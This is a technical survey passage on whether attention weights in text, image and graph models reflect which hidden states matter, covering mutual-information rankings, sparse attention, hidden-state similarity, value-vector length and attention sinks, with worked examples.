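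On AG News, the attention of the model trained to attend differently diverged from the original's by 0.664, close to the maximum of 0.69, so the two models attended to almost entirely different positions. Accuracy stayed at 0.96 and τ fell by only 0.05. The most-attended states are therefore the most informative in both models, although their positions differ. Wen and colleagues see these results as a sign that attention is robust to manipulation, but we would expect the same results if each model's attention describes its own computation, and also if information about the output appears wherever the weight goes.

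### Weight creates information

In these models, the hidden states affect the output only through their weighted sum. Suppose two independent hidden states are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and their attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The sum always has the same sign as the first state, so if the output is the sign of the sum, it carries one bit about the first state and none about the second. If the weights are swapped, the output carries one bit about the second state and none about the first. This is true even if neither state is related to the correct answer.

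The same happens with more states. Suppose each state contributes a number to the output score, and these numbers are independent and follow the same normal distribution. The correlation between contribution i and the score is then

ρ_i = a_i / √(a_1² + … + a_T²)

and the mutual information between them is −½ log₂(1 − ρ_i²) bits. The weights from the earlier example give these values:

| Attention weight | Mutual information with the score |
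|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.27 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.11 bits |
| 0.10 | 0.02 bits |
| 0.05 | 0.004 bits |

The two rankings are identical, so τ_w is 1. It would be 1 for any unequal attention weights, including random ones in an untrained network.

Real hidden states are not independent, which weakens the effect. If a BiLSTM copies the same evidence into every state, all the states are equally informative whatever their weights, and their estimated order reflects only noise. The effect also depends on how outputs are grouped. In the two-state example, the exact sum can be 1, 0.8, −0.8 or −1, and each value identifies both states. Each state then shares one bit with the output, so the heavier one has no advantage. The advantage returns when coarse groups merge nearby scores, as Wen and colleagues' five output groups would often do.

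So the arithmetic doesn't guarantee a high τ, and dot-product attention, which feeds the same kind of weighted sum, had a much lower τ in the same study. But this isn't strong evidence against circularity. Wen and colleagues noticed that the models with low τ tended to have more even attention weights, and when the weights are nearly equal, the arithmetic also predicts only small differences in information.

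The choice of which state to attend to can also carry information. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) added the four tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" to every IMDB review and let the model attend only to these and to the first five words. The added tokens are the same in every review, so they contain no evidence about its rating, but the attention mechanism had access to the whole review when it assigned its weights. In a model that summed the weighted vectors, it put 68.0 per cent of its weight on "A" in positive reviews, and 93.5 per cent on the four added tokens in negative ones, nearly all of it on "B", "C" and "D". The rest of the model could then predict the rating from which token had received the weight.

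Pooling by rank would make these empty tokens look highly informative. The pool for rank 1 would contain mostly "A" when the output is positive and mostly "B" or "C" when it is negative, so the content of the top state would nearly determine the output. Pooling by position would give no information, because "A" never changes. In Wen and colleagues' classifiers, each score depends on only one hidden state. But a BiLSTM state can summarize the whole text, so the same shortcut is possible, though nobody has shown that these classifiers use it.

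### Faithfulness or circularity?

The circularity doesn't matter if the claim is only that the output depended more on heavily attended states, because the weighted sum creates that dependence. This would be a modest kind of faithfulness. It resembles the earlier result that, with fixed weights, the gradients with respect to the hidden states always give the same ranking as the attention weights.

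Wen and colleagues make the stronger claim that attention learns to find informative states. For that to be true, those states must be informative for some reason other than the weight they receive. Neither a high τ in a normally trained model nor the test with relearned attention can show this, because both models compute their output from their own weighted sums.

The fixed-attention test could address this circularity, depending on what the fixed weights were. If they were unequal and unrelated to the text, the heavily weighted states could have become informative because of their weight, both through the sum and through training. A large drop in τ would then mean that weight alone isn't enough to make a state informative. If the fixed weights were all equal, there were no heavily weighted states to examine, so the test didn't address circularity.

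The paper doesn't make clear whether the weights were all equal. It describes them as "forced to a constant", which suggests they were. But the stated purpose was to see whether the BiLSTM would move informative states to positions with high attention, and if the weights are equal, no position has higher attention than any other.

If the attention weights are all equal, every rank is tied, and τ is undefined in Vigna's formulation. A program might report the undefined value as 0, but since τ can't exceed 1, it could then fall by at most 1. It fell by more than 1 on four datasets, and on bAbI 1 it must have ended below −0.7. So either the weights were unequal, or the software broke the ties in some arbitrary way, such as by position in the text.

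The second possibility seems more likely, because a τ below −0.7 is hard to explain if the weights were unequal. It would mean that the states with the most influence on the sum were mostly the least informative about the result. If ties were broken by position, it would only mean that information tended to increase towards one end of the text. In that case the drops reflect the relationship between information and word order, and are not evidence that attention finds informative states.

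### Were the states informative before attention chose them?

A better test measures how informative each hidden state is in a model whose attention weights are equal throughout training. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) did something close to this in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, scoring each hidden state by the probability that the model would give to the correct answer if it attended to that state alone. In the film-review classifier, *moving* alone gives a probability of 0.88 that the review is positive, *film* gives 0.73 and *overlong* gives 0.02. If the correct label is positive, this ranking matches the ranking by attention weight, unlike the removal ranking.

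For each text, Snell and colleagues checked whether the most-attended state was among the top 5 per cent by this score. They used scores from the same model, and then scores from a separate model that they had trained with equal attention weights. These are the percentages of texts that passed:

| Dataset | Expected by chance | Scores from the same model | Scores from the equal-weights model |
|---|---|---|---|
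| IMDB | 5 | 60 | 53 |
| AG News | 6 | 48 | 39 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 5 | 63 | 65 |
| SST | 8 | 25 | 20 |

Unequal weights cannot have produced the differences between states in the equal-weights model, yet learned attention picked out that model's high-scoring states far more often than chance. This is the best evidence that attention favors states that would be useful anyway. The comparison does not directly test Wen and colleagues' result, because it measures evidence for the correct answer instead of mutual information with the output.

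Training explains why both directions are possible. In a two-class model with a linear decoder, let z_i be the output score that state i would give alone, with a positive sign if it favours the correct answer. The model's score is z = Σ a_i z_i, and differentiating it gives

∂z/∂e_i = a_i (z_i − z)  and  ∂z/∂h_i = a_i u

where e_i is the attention score of state i and u is the decoder's weight vector with the same sign convention. By the first equation, training raises the attention score of any state that supports the correct answer more strongly than the current average. By the second, training pushes hardest on the states with the largest weights to supply such support. Attention follows information and information follows attention, so a correlation measured after training can't show which came first.

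Snell and colleagues argue that hidden states mostly become informative before the model learns to attend to them. Early in training, attention is roughly uniform, and the model learns which input words tend to occur with which outputs. They tested this with a translation-style model that had to copy its input. When every input was a reordering of the same 40 words, the model could not use co-occurrence to learn which input word produced which output word, and training sometimes failed. When they drew each input's 40 words from a set of 60, co-occurrence became useful and training succeeded with all 20 random seeds.

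In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for a simplified classifier with one attention layer and no encoder. They measure how strongly a token s is linked to the labels by its average signed frequency α_s, which is its occurrences in positive texts minus those in negative texts, divided by the total number of tokens. One training step of size η moves the token's vector by about (η/2) α_s v, where v is the output vector. Attention is still nearly uniform at that point, but the vectors already reflect which tokens predict the label.

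They then fixed the vectors and trained only the attention, much as Wen and colleagues relearned attention over fixed states. If attention settles on a stable direction, it gives the greatest weight to the predictive token in every text. It may also select some, but not all, of the irrelevant tokens. The proof assumes that each text contains exactly one predictive token, that this token occurs with only one label, and that all other tokens are equally common with both labels. Real reviews break these assumptions, though Wu and colleagues found similar patterns in a two-layer model trained on IMDB and Yelp reviews.

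### Average ranks and single documents

A heat map shows one document, whereas Wen and colleagues' τ compares ranks averaged over a whole test set. The averaged ranks can be right even when the ranks for many individual documents are wrong.

Suppose that each of 100 documents has two hidden states, each +1 or −1. In 70 documents, the more-attended state always matches the output and the other is random. In the remaining 30, the less-attended state always matches and the more-attended one is random. Across all 100, the more-attended state matches the output 85 per cent of the time and carries 0.39 bits of information about it, while the less-attended state matches 65 per cent of the time and carries 0.07 bits. The pooled rankings by attention and by information therefore agree perfectly (τ = 1), even though the less-attended state is the more informative one in 30 documents.

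Snell and colleagues' results suggest that such documents are common. In a 179-token IMDB review, the top 5 per cent of states are the best nine, and in 40 per cent of reviews the most-attended state was not among the model's own top 5 per cent. The test is much stricter for SST sentences, which average 19 tokens, because at that length the most-attended state has to score highest. It did so in only 25 per cent of sentences. In some of the failures, the most-attended state may be strong evidence for the wrong answer, and mutual information would count such a state as informative.

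Pooling also explains how τ can be so stable across random seeds, even though Wiegreffe and Pinter found that a new seed can change which states receive attention in a single text.

Two of the eleven datasets, AG News and 20 Newsgroups, are also weak test cases, because models do almost as well on them with equal attention weights. A high τ on these datasets is poor evidence that attention had to find the informative states for the model to succeed.

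### Why 0.92 does not contradict the results of 2019

Jain and Wallace found weak correlations between attention and the importance of input words. Wen and colleagues instead compared attention with the information in the hidden states. They list this focus on hidden states as a limitation, because a complete explanation would also have to connect the output with the model's input.

The calculations also differ. Jain and Wallace computed τ separately for each text and averaged the results. In the example with 100 documents, this gives 1 for 70 documents and −1 for 30, so the mean is 0.40, whereas pooling first gives 1. They also used unweighted τ on all the words, while Wen and colleagues used weighted τ and left out most states with tiny weights. These differences all tend to make the later study's number higher, and nobody has separated their effects by computing both measures on the same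 models.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the comparison between attention and mutual information either. Later researchers have used mutual information to find important states without comparing it with attention. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) measured it at successive points as language models reasoned and found sharp peaks, mostly at words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Preventing the models from producing these words harmed their reasoning, while suppressing other words had little effect. Wen and colleagues didn't test importance this way. The test is imprecise, though, because banning a word also changes the text that follows it.

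## Which attention mechanisms indicate informative states best?

Wen and colleagues trained nine combinations of encoder and attention mechanism. The best had an average τ of 0.92, while models with dot-product attention averaged less than half of that. If the mechanism matters this much, designers could make attention weights more informative by choosing a better one. But most of the "dot-product" models used a simpler mechanism than the one in transformers, and the way τ is weighted may exaggerate the gap.

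### Three scoring functions

The mechanisms differ only in how they compute the score e_i of a hidden state h_i. In question answering and natural language inference, the score also depends on a query vector q, which represents the question or one of the two sentences. If W and U are learned matrices, v is a learned vector and m is the length of h_i, the scores are:

Additive: e_i = v · tanh(W h_i + U q)

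Dot-product: e_i = h_i · q / √m

Deep: e_i = D(W h_i + U q)

D is a stack of fully connected layers with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Additive attention therefore has one nonlinear layer, deep attention has several, and dot-product attention has none. Dot-product attention gives high scores to states that point in the same direction as the query.

Averaged over all datasets, encoders and runs, weighted τ was 0.80 for additive attention, 0.74 for deep attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention. Dot-product attention did worse than the other two on every dataset and with every encoder. These are the averages for the other two by encoder:

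| Encoder | Additive | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Convolutional | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Each token separately | about 0.60 | about 0.59 |

The last row can be calculated from the other figures if the overall averages weight each encoder equally. Extra layers in the scoring function did not improve results overall.

All three mechanisms had lower τ on question answering and inference than on classification, especially with the encoder that handles each token separately. That encoder is badly suited to these tasks because if a story says that Mary is in the kitchen and John is in the garden, the hidden state for *kitchen* contains nothing about Mary. Models without a recurrent encoder were also much less accurate at question answering, so their τ may be low partly because they failed to learn the task.

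### A linear layer under another name

The seven classification datasets have no query. For these, Wen and colleagues dropped the term U q from additive and deep attention, and replaced dot-product attention with

e_i = w · h_i

where w is a learned vector. This is a single linear layer. It amounts to a dot product with one query that the model learns in training and then uses for every text.

The average of 0.45 gives very little information about transformers. Each position in a transformer computes its own query, so one hidden state can get a high score from one position and a low score from another. The weighted sum also passes through further layers instead of going straight to a single-layer decoder.

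The low τ may be due to linear scoring. Strong evidence for either class should get a high attention score, but a linear score that rises with evidence for one class falls with evidence for the other. In the film-review classifier, *moving*, *overlong* and *film* contribute 2, −4 and 1 to the output score. Ranking them by contribution puts *overlong* last, and reversing the order puts *moving* last. A layer with ReLU can compute the size of each contribution as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which gives 2, 4 and 1. This is only a possible explanation, because an encoder could compensate by storing the strength of the evidence in a separate component of the hidden state.

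Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) gave a clear example of this with artificial data in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*. Each input consisted of nine points in a plane, one of which determined the class. The researchers arranged the points so that no linear score could separate the relevant ones from the irrelevant ones. The trained model still classified every input correctly, but it gave the relevant point the highest score only about 67 per cent of the time.

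### Tests on input words

Jain and Wallace found that additive and dot-product attention gave "generally comparable" results in their tests. Those tests concerned words, not hidden states, so the results don't contradict the gap in τ.

Another test on words did favour additive attention. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) deleted words from the inputs of classifiers with five kinds of encoder, on five datasets. Its dot-product attention also used a single learned query. The averages were:

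| Measure | Ranking of words | Additive | Dot-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions flipped by deleting the top word | attention | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| | gradient × attention | 11.7% | 8.2% |
| Share of words deleted before a flip | attention | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| | gradient × attention | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Part of this difference arises because decisions were easier to flip in the models with additive attention, whichever ranking was used. But attention also fell further behind the better ranking in the dot-product models, by 0.19 of the words compared with 0.12 in the additive models.

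The encoders ranked in nearly the reverse of their order in Wen and colleagues' results. Deleting the most-attended word flipped 9.3 per cent of decisions with a convolutional encoder, 8.0 per cent with one that handles each word separately, 6.2 per cent with either of two recurrent encoders, and 4.8 per cent with the transformer BERT. So the best encoder depends on whether one wants to rank hidden states or words. Attention matched the information in hidden states best in a BiLSTM with additive attention, but it is a better guide to words in encoders that mix less information between positions.

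### Why nearly equal weights rank states poorly

Low τ tended to go with even attention weights. One reason is that training has little to gain from ordering nearly equal weights correctly. Swapping the weights of states i and j changes the context vector by

(a_i − a_j) × (h_j − h_i)

Swapping weights of 0.60 and 0.05 has about 14 times the effect of swapping weights of 0.27 and 0.23, because the first factor, the difference between the weights, is 0.55 instead of 0.04.

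Attention weights can also stay nearly equal because the rest of the model can do the task without focused attention. Pandey and colleagues gave one model a classifier with a hidden layer. The classifier learned to recognise six classes from plain averages of the points before the scoring function learned to find the relevant point. The trained model was fully accurate, but for three of the six classes it tended to give irrelevant points more weight than the relevant one.

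Some of the gap between 0.80 and 0.45 may come from the way τ is weighted. In the earlier example, where the average weights were 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, a ranking that got the first rank right and reversed the other three still had a weighted τ of 0.70. With weights of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23, the same ranking has a weighted τ of only 0.05.

### Sharpening the weights with temperature

To see whether more unequal weights would raise τ, Wen and colleagues replaced softmax with Gumbel-softmax in all 99 of their model settings:

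a_i = exp((e_i + g_i)/t) / Σ_j exp((e_j + g_j)/t)

Each g_i is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and t is the temperature, which they set to 0.8. Without the noise, dividing the scores by t raises each softmax weight to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the film review, this gives:

| Token | Score | Weight at t = 1 | Weight at t = 0.8 | Weight at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
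| moving | 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| film | 1 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| overlong | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Lowering the temperature never changes the order of the attention weights. A temperature of 0.8 also barely changes the ratio between weights that are almost equal. With weights of 0.27 and 0.23, the ratio rises from 1.17 to 1.22. A model could cancel the effect in training by learning scores that are 20 per cent smaller.

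The noise may matter more. Its standard deviation is 1.28, larger than the gap between the scores of *moving* and *film*. Each state's probability of getting the largest noisy score equals its ordinary softmax weight, so *moving* would get the largest score in only 67 per cent of draws. A model that needs the evidence from *moving* every time has to learn scores that are further apart. But if the noise remains after training, the same text can produce a different heat map on each run.

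With Gumbel-softmax, τ rose or stayed the same in 85 of the 99 settings. This happened in 59 of 63 settings for classification, 20 of 27 for question answering and 6 of 9 for inference. By mechanism, it happened in 31 of 33 settings for additive attention, 28 for deep and 25 for dot-product. Where τ did not change, it was already close to 1.

These counts show the direction of the change but not its size. Sharper weights can also raise weighted τ without changing the rankings. In the example where only the first rank is right, a temperature of 0.8 raises weighted τ from 0.70 to 0.80. Comparing the unweighted τ of both versions would show whether the rankings had improved.

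### Sparsemax and hard attention

Softmax gives every state at least a little weight. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a function that can give weights of exactly zero. Sparsemax finds the weights that are closest to the scores, by minimising Σ (a_i − e_i)² over all non-negative weights that sum to 1. The solution is

a_i = max(0, e_i − θ)

where the threshold θ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to 1. For the film review's scores of 2, 1 and 0, θ is 1 and *moving* gets all the attention. If the scores were half as large, θ would be 0.25, and *moving*, *film* and *overlong* would get 0.75, 0.25 and 0. *AdaSplash-2* (2026), which speeds up sparse attention in transformers, uses a family of functions called entmax that has softmax at one setting and sparsemax at another.

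Sparsemax never gives a lower weight to a state with a higher score, so applying it to a trained model's scores changes the ranking only by creating ties, mostly at zero. Training a model with sparsemax can also change the scores. Martins and Astudillo's derivatives show that when a state has zero weight, its score receives no gradient unless it is exactly at the threshold. If sparsemax wrongly excludes a state, training on that text therefore can't directly correct the mistake.

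Hard attention goes further and passes a single hidden state to the decoder. During training, models often sample this state with probabilities equal to the attention weights. We then know which state the decoder received, but the choice of state can itself carry information, as it did with the empty tokens that Bai and colleagues added to film reviews.

### Three tests of sparse attention

Researchers have disagreed about whether sparse attention explains a model better, partly because they tested different claims.

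In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with word importance while varying how sparse the attention was, using BiLSTMs with additive attention and transformers with dot-product attention. On IMDB, attention agreed less with word importance as it became sparser. They suggest that sparsity may make the encoder spread information over different hidden states. In all their models, attention agreed much better with the importance of hidden states than with word importance, and they acknowledge that sparse attention may identify influential hidden states.

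Another of their results is hard to interpret. They report a strong negative correlation between the sparsity setting and the entropy of word importance, and conclude that importance becomes more spread out as attention becomes sparser. But they define the setting so that larger values make attention sparser, so a negative correlation means that importance becomes more concentrated.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treated an explanation as a message. An explainer selects a few words from a text, and a "layperson" (a simple linear model or a human) guesses the classifier's decision from them. When the message consisted of the most-attended words, the linear model guessed correctly more often with sparsemax attention than with softmax on four of five datasets, by between 0.3 percentage points (IMDB) and 4.2 (SNLI). On AG News, sparsemax was 1.7 points worse.

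However, each kind of attention belonged to a separately trained classifier, and Treviso and Martins warn that success rates are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier. One classifier's decisions may be easier to guess than another's. Human readers did no better with sparsemax, guessing 89.0 per cent of decisions correctly on IMDB and 68.3 per cent on SNLI, compared with 89.3 and 72.0 per cent with softmax. The comparison between attention and gradients is firmer because both explained the same softmax classifier. With the linear model, attention beat gradients by 93.1 to 86.3 per cent on IMDB. This shows that the most-attended words are informative to someone else, but not whether the classifier relied on them.

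Pandey and colleagues built tasks in which they knew where the relevant evidence was. In one, each input was a set of nine small photographs, exactly one of which showed a car, a plane or a bird, and the model had to say which. They then checked how often the relevant photograph received the highest score. The model averaged either the raw photographs or their hidden states from the sixth layer of the scoring network. In a third test, the inputs were artificial points. The results, in per cent, were:

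| Attention | Raw photographs | Hidden states | Artificial points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80 | 86 | 78 |
| Softmax with a penalty on even weights | 80 | 84 | 77 |
| Sparsemax | 91 | 86 | 77 |
| Spherical softmax | 91 | 91 | 72 |
| Hard | 88 | 87 | 12 |

Sparsemax was clearly better only when the model averaged raw photographs. Spherical softmax makes each weight proportional to the square of the score, so it can give a large weight to a strongly negative score. It helped with both kinds of average but not with the artificial points. Hard attention lowered accuracy on the photographs from about 95 to 74 per cent when the model used hidden states.

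The same attention weights can pass one of the three tests and fail another. As in the earlier example, a model might store the evidence from other words in the hidden state at *the* and attend to that state. Its weights would fail Meister and colleagues' test because *the* is unimportant, and Treviso and Martins' test because *the* gives a reader no information. Evidence couldn't be combined this way in Pandey and colleagues' task, because the model scores each photograph separately.

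Their test has a different limitation, because it compares attention with the evidence for the correct label instead of with what the model used. In one of their artificial examples, the scoring function ranked one of the three relevant classes below the irrelevant points. The classifier learned to recognise that class from an average made up mostly of irrelevant points, and made no mistakes. The attention weights described that average correctly, but they count as wrong under the test.

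### Image patches

Models that classify microscope slides are structured much like the simple text classifier. They cut a slide into patches, encode each patch separately and combine the resulting vectors with attention. Pathologists have marked the tumours on some slides, so researchers can check whether the patches with the highest attention weights contain tumour tissue.

In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) compared several such models on lymph node slides. The middle column shows how well each model separated slides with tumours from those without, measured by the area under the ROC curve. The last column shows how well each model's attention weights detected tumour patches, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. Both measures have a maximum of 100.

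| Model | Classifying slides | Detecting tumour patches by attention |
|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| CLAM | 99.7 | 94.4 |
| DSMIL | 98.9 | 80.6 |
| TransMIL | 99.9 | 28.2 |

ABMIL is the standard design, with one set of weights over separately encoded patches. TransMIL is a transformer, so its layers mix information between patches. It classified the slides best, but its attention was by far the worst at locating the tumours. On small sets of handwritten digits with known evidence, the difference was much smaller, and TransMIL's attention did better than ABMIL's on one of two tasks. In *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification*, a pathologist likewise found that attention rollout tended to highlight the background of slides.

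Training can matter as much as the scoring function. Chraki and colleagues added a second set of attention weights to ABMIL and trained it to stay close to the first set while producing a different prediction. On a task that depended on pairs of digits, this raised the first set's score for finding supporting evidence from 76.9 to 85.7 without changing the formula for the weights. It made no difference on the other digit task.

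The second set was more useful for finding evidence against a prediction, which ordinary attention can't distinguish from irrelevant material. When Chraki and colleagues scored supporting and opposing evidence together on that other task, the two trained sets reached 89.7, ABMIL's attention 53.1 and random weights 31.2. When they removed patches from slides in order of importance, the new model's confidence fell steadily, while ABMIL's did not. But they ranked the new model's patches by the difference between the two sets, so this result doesn't show that its main attention weights were more faithful.

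The results of removal tests on images also depend on what replaces the missing parts. In a study of breast MRI scans, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that explanation methods did about as well as random masking when a fixed intensity replaced the removed regions. Masking the regions in the attention layers separated the methods much more clearly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends using attention maps for a quick look and confirming them with more detailed methods or expert annotations.

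### Graph networks

Graph networks update each node by combining information from its neighbours, and many use attention to weight those neighbours. Recent evidence suggests that attention explains these networks' outputs more faithfully when the weights are more unequal. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) trained some models with a penalty on the entropy of their attention, which encourages unequal weights. Attention was the most faithful of three explanation methods for these models, while GNNExplainer, which is applied after training, did best for the models trained without the penalty.

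*i-WiViG* (2025), which treats the parts of an image as a graph, also used a sparsity penalty. On one dataset of scenes, its attention weights had a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.09 and 0.03 for the weights from two other explanation methods. On a test that inserts and deletes the highlighted parts, it scored 0.51, and the others scored 0.21 and 0.04. The penalty may not account for the whole difference, since the methods also differ in other ways.

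Sparsity may look better in graphs because these tests remove neighbours or connections, which are close to what the attention weights multiply, whereas Meister and colleagues asked about words whose information an encoder had already mixed. Graph networks with several layers also mix information, though, and *Revisiting Attention Weights as Interpretations of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) found that averaging the weights over layers was not enough to explain the output. Its alternative, which follows the connections through the layers, did better.

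*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) tested sparse weights in networks whose connections can join more than two nodes. On one dataset, removing the neighbour with the largest weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random neighbour. The ratio fell to 3.0 with ten neighbours removed, and the effect was weaker on a social network. As in Serrano and Smith's experiments, random removal is an easy baseline to beat, and the comparison doesn't show whether another ranking would have found more influential neighbours.

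## Why can a heavily attended hidden state matter little?

A hidden state's effect on the output depends on its attention weight, its own vector, the other states, and what the model does with the weighted sum afterwards. Even the most-attended state can therefore have almost no effect. Researchers have found five ways this can happen, and several can occur in the same model.

### Hidden states that are nearly alike

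If all the hidden states of a text were the same vector, their weighted average would be that vector whatever the weights. Recurrent encoders go some way towards this, because each position passes a running summary to the next. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured the similarity of hidden states with a quantity called conicity:

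conicity = (1/m) Σ cos(h_i, h̄)

Here m is the number of hidden states, h̄ is their mean, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if at right angles. A conicity near 1 means all the states lie in a narrow cone. In the film review with *moving*, *overlong* and *film*, the mean is (0, 0.33) and the conicity is only 0.11.

In ordinary LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets. Vectors with random directions score above 0 because each one is part of the mean it is compared with. Their conicity is about 1/√m for m vectors, or 0.07 for a review of 179 tokens. Mohankumar and colleagues' random baselines ranged from 0.02 to 0.30, and the LSTM's states were much more alike than the baseline on every dataset.

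They tried two ways of reducing conicity. One subtracts from each new hidden state its component along the sum of the earlier states, which leaves the two at right angles. The other, diversity training, adds the conicity to the quantity that training minimises. These are the results of diversity training on five of the datasets, with accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Conicity, ordinary LSTM | Conicity, diverse LSTM | Accuracy, ordinary LSTM | Accuracy, diverse LSTM | Accuracy without context |
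|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.06 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 92.9 |
| SNLI | 0.56 | 0.12 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| bAbI 1 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| CNN | 0.45 | 0.06 | 63.1 | 58.2 | 37.4 |

The last column shows results for a network that processes each word separately. On IMDB it did almost as well as the diverse LSTM, so the LSTM's encoder may have become diverse partly by discarding context that the task hardly needs. This cannot explain the diversity on bAbI 1, because a model without context fails at that task.

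Diversity training changed the results of both the removal test and the permutation test. When Mohankumar and colleagues removed hidden states in order of attention, the decisions of ordinary LSTMs on several datasets didn't change until a large fraction of the states was gone, while those of the diverse LSTMs changed much sooner. Shuffling the attention weights barely affected the ordinary models' outputs on several datasets but changed the diverse models' outputs considerably. In the removal test, one exception was paraphrase detection on pairs of questions, where the diverse LSTM's decisions still changed late, probably because they depend on the whole sentence. Another was question answering, where even the ordinary LSTM's decisions changed early, because it attended to the answer itself.

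Faster flips could simply mean more brittle decisions, as in Serrano and Smith's models without an encoder, but attention also improved by another measure. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second network to find a small set of words that was enough for the prediction. On IMDB, these words made up 22 per cent of the text and received 47 per cent of the attention in the ordinary model. In the diverse model, they made up 17 per cent and received 76 per cent. The diverse model's attention also correlated better with the gradients of the words on every dataset except SNLI.

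But the weights can still be meaningful when conicity is high. Suppose we add (10, 10) to all three hidden states of the film review. The weights sum to 1, so the context vector also moves by (10, 10), and the decoder cancels this when it subtracts the second component from the first. The output is unchanged for any set of weights, but conicity rises from 0.11 to 0.99. The permutation test is better evidence because it directly measures how much permuting the weights changes the output. Diversity training produces a new model, so it doesn't help interpret the old model's weights.

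### Large weights on short vectors

A transformer's attention layer transforms each hidden state before adding it to the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of one head at position i as

y_i = Σ_j a_ij f(x_j)

where x_j is the hidden state at position j, and f applies the value transformation and then the head's output matrix. A weight of 0.7 on a vector f(x) of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.35. A weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 4 contributes one of length 1.2. The less-attended state therefore adds more than three times as much to the sum.

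Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of each contribution, a_ij ‖f(x_j)‖, and did so for BERT's 144 heads on 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths ‖f(x)‖ was 22 per cent of their mean. In the most variable head, these lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to a marker that separates passages, although changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. The large weights had little effect because they tended to fall on short vectors (the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69), which kept the marker's contributions small. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06).

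Rarer words also had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), whereas the weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words, which a heat map of weights cannot show. In a German–English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched words across the two languages more accurately using the lengths of the contributions than using the weights.

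A contribution's length is still an incomplete measure of how much it matters. Two long contributions cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long contribution has no effect if later layers are insensitive to its direction.

### Why attention sinks form

The separator in BERT was an early example of an attention sink, a position that receives much attention regardless of its content. In today's language models the sink is usually the first token, often a marker for the beginning of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that gave this marker an average weight of more than 0.8. The share was 46 per cent of 1,024 heads in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73 per cent of 5,120 at 70 billion, and 78 per cent of 16,128 at 405 billion.

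One explanation for sinks is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head's weight has to go somewhere even when the head has no useful information to add. If the weight goes to a position whose value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues illustrated this with a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. The first token's value vector was the shortest of those they compared, and the apostrophe's was the longest.

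*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In one such task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a single attention layer puts substantial weight on ordinary tokens where the output should be zero, the value transformation has to shrink those tokens almost to nothing. The layer then can't compute the average at the trigger, because it uses the same value vectors there. The weight must therefore go to the first token, which never carries any content. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one position.

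Ran-Milo also showed that the task needs no sink if the layer uses ReLU instead of softmax, because the attention weights can then all be zero. The behavior of trained models matched the proofs.

Barbero and colleagues offer a second explanation. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many layers the hidden states can become too similar. A head that attends to a sink mixes very little. Removing the first marker from a prompt to Gemma 7B made a one-word change, such as *greatest* to *best*, spread much further through the hidden states. Small models they trained on 128-token texts developed almost no sinks, and sinks became common with longer training texts. The two explanations are compatible, since a head that adds nothing also mixes nothing.

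The hidden state at a sink is often very long, but its value vector is short. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found this at the first token, and traced the large attention weights to the angle between that token's key and the queries. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2 the first token's hidden state suddenly lengthens around layer 2, where the sink appears, and suggests that one triggers the other. The mechanism probably varies between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identified the parts of GPT-2 that produce its sink, but each of those parts is missing from at least one other model that also has sinks.

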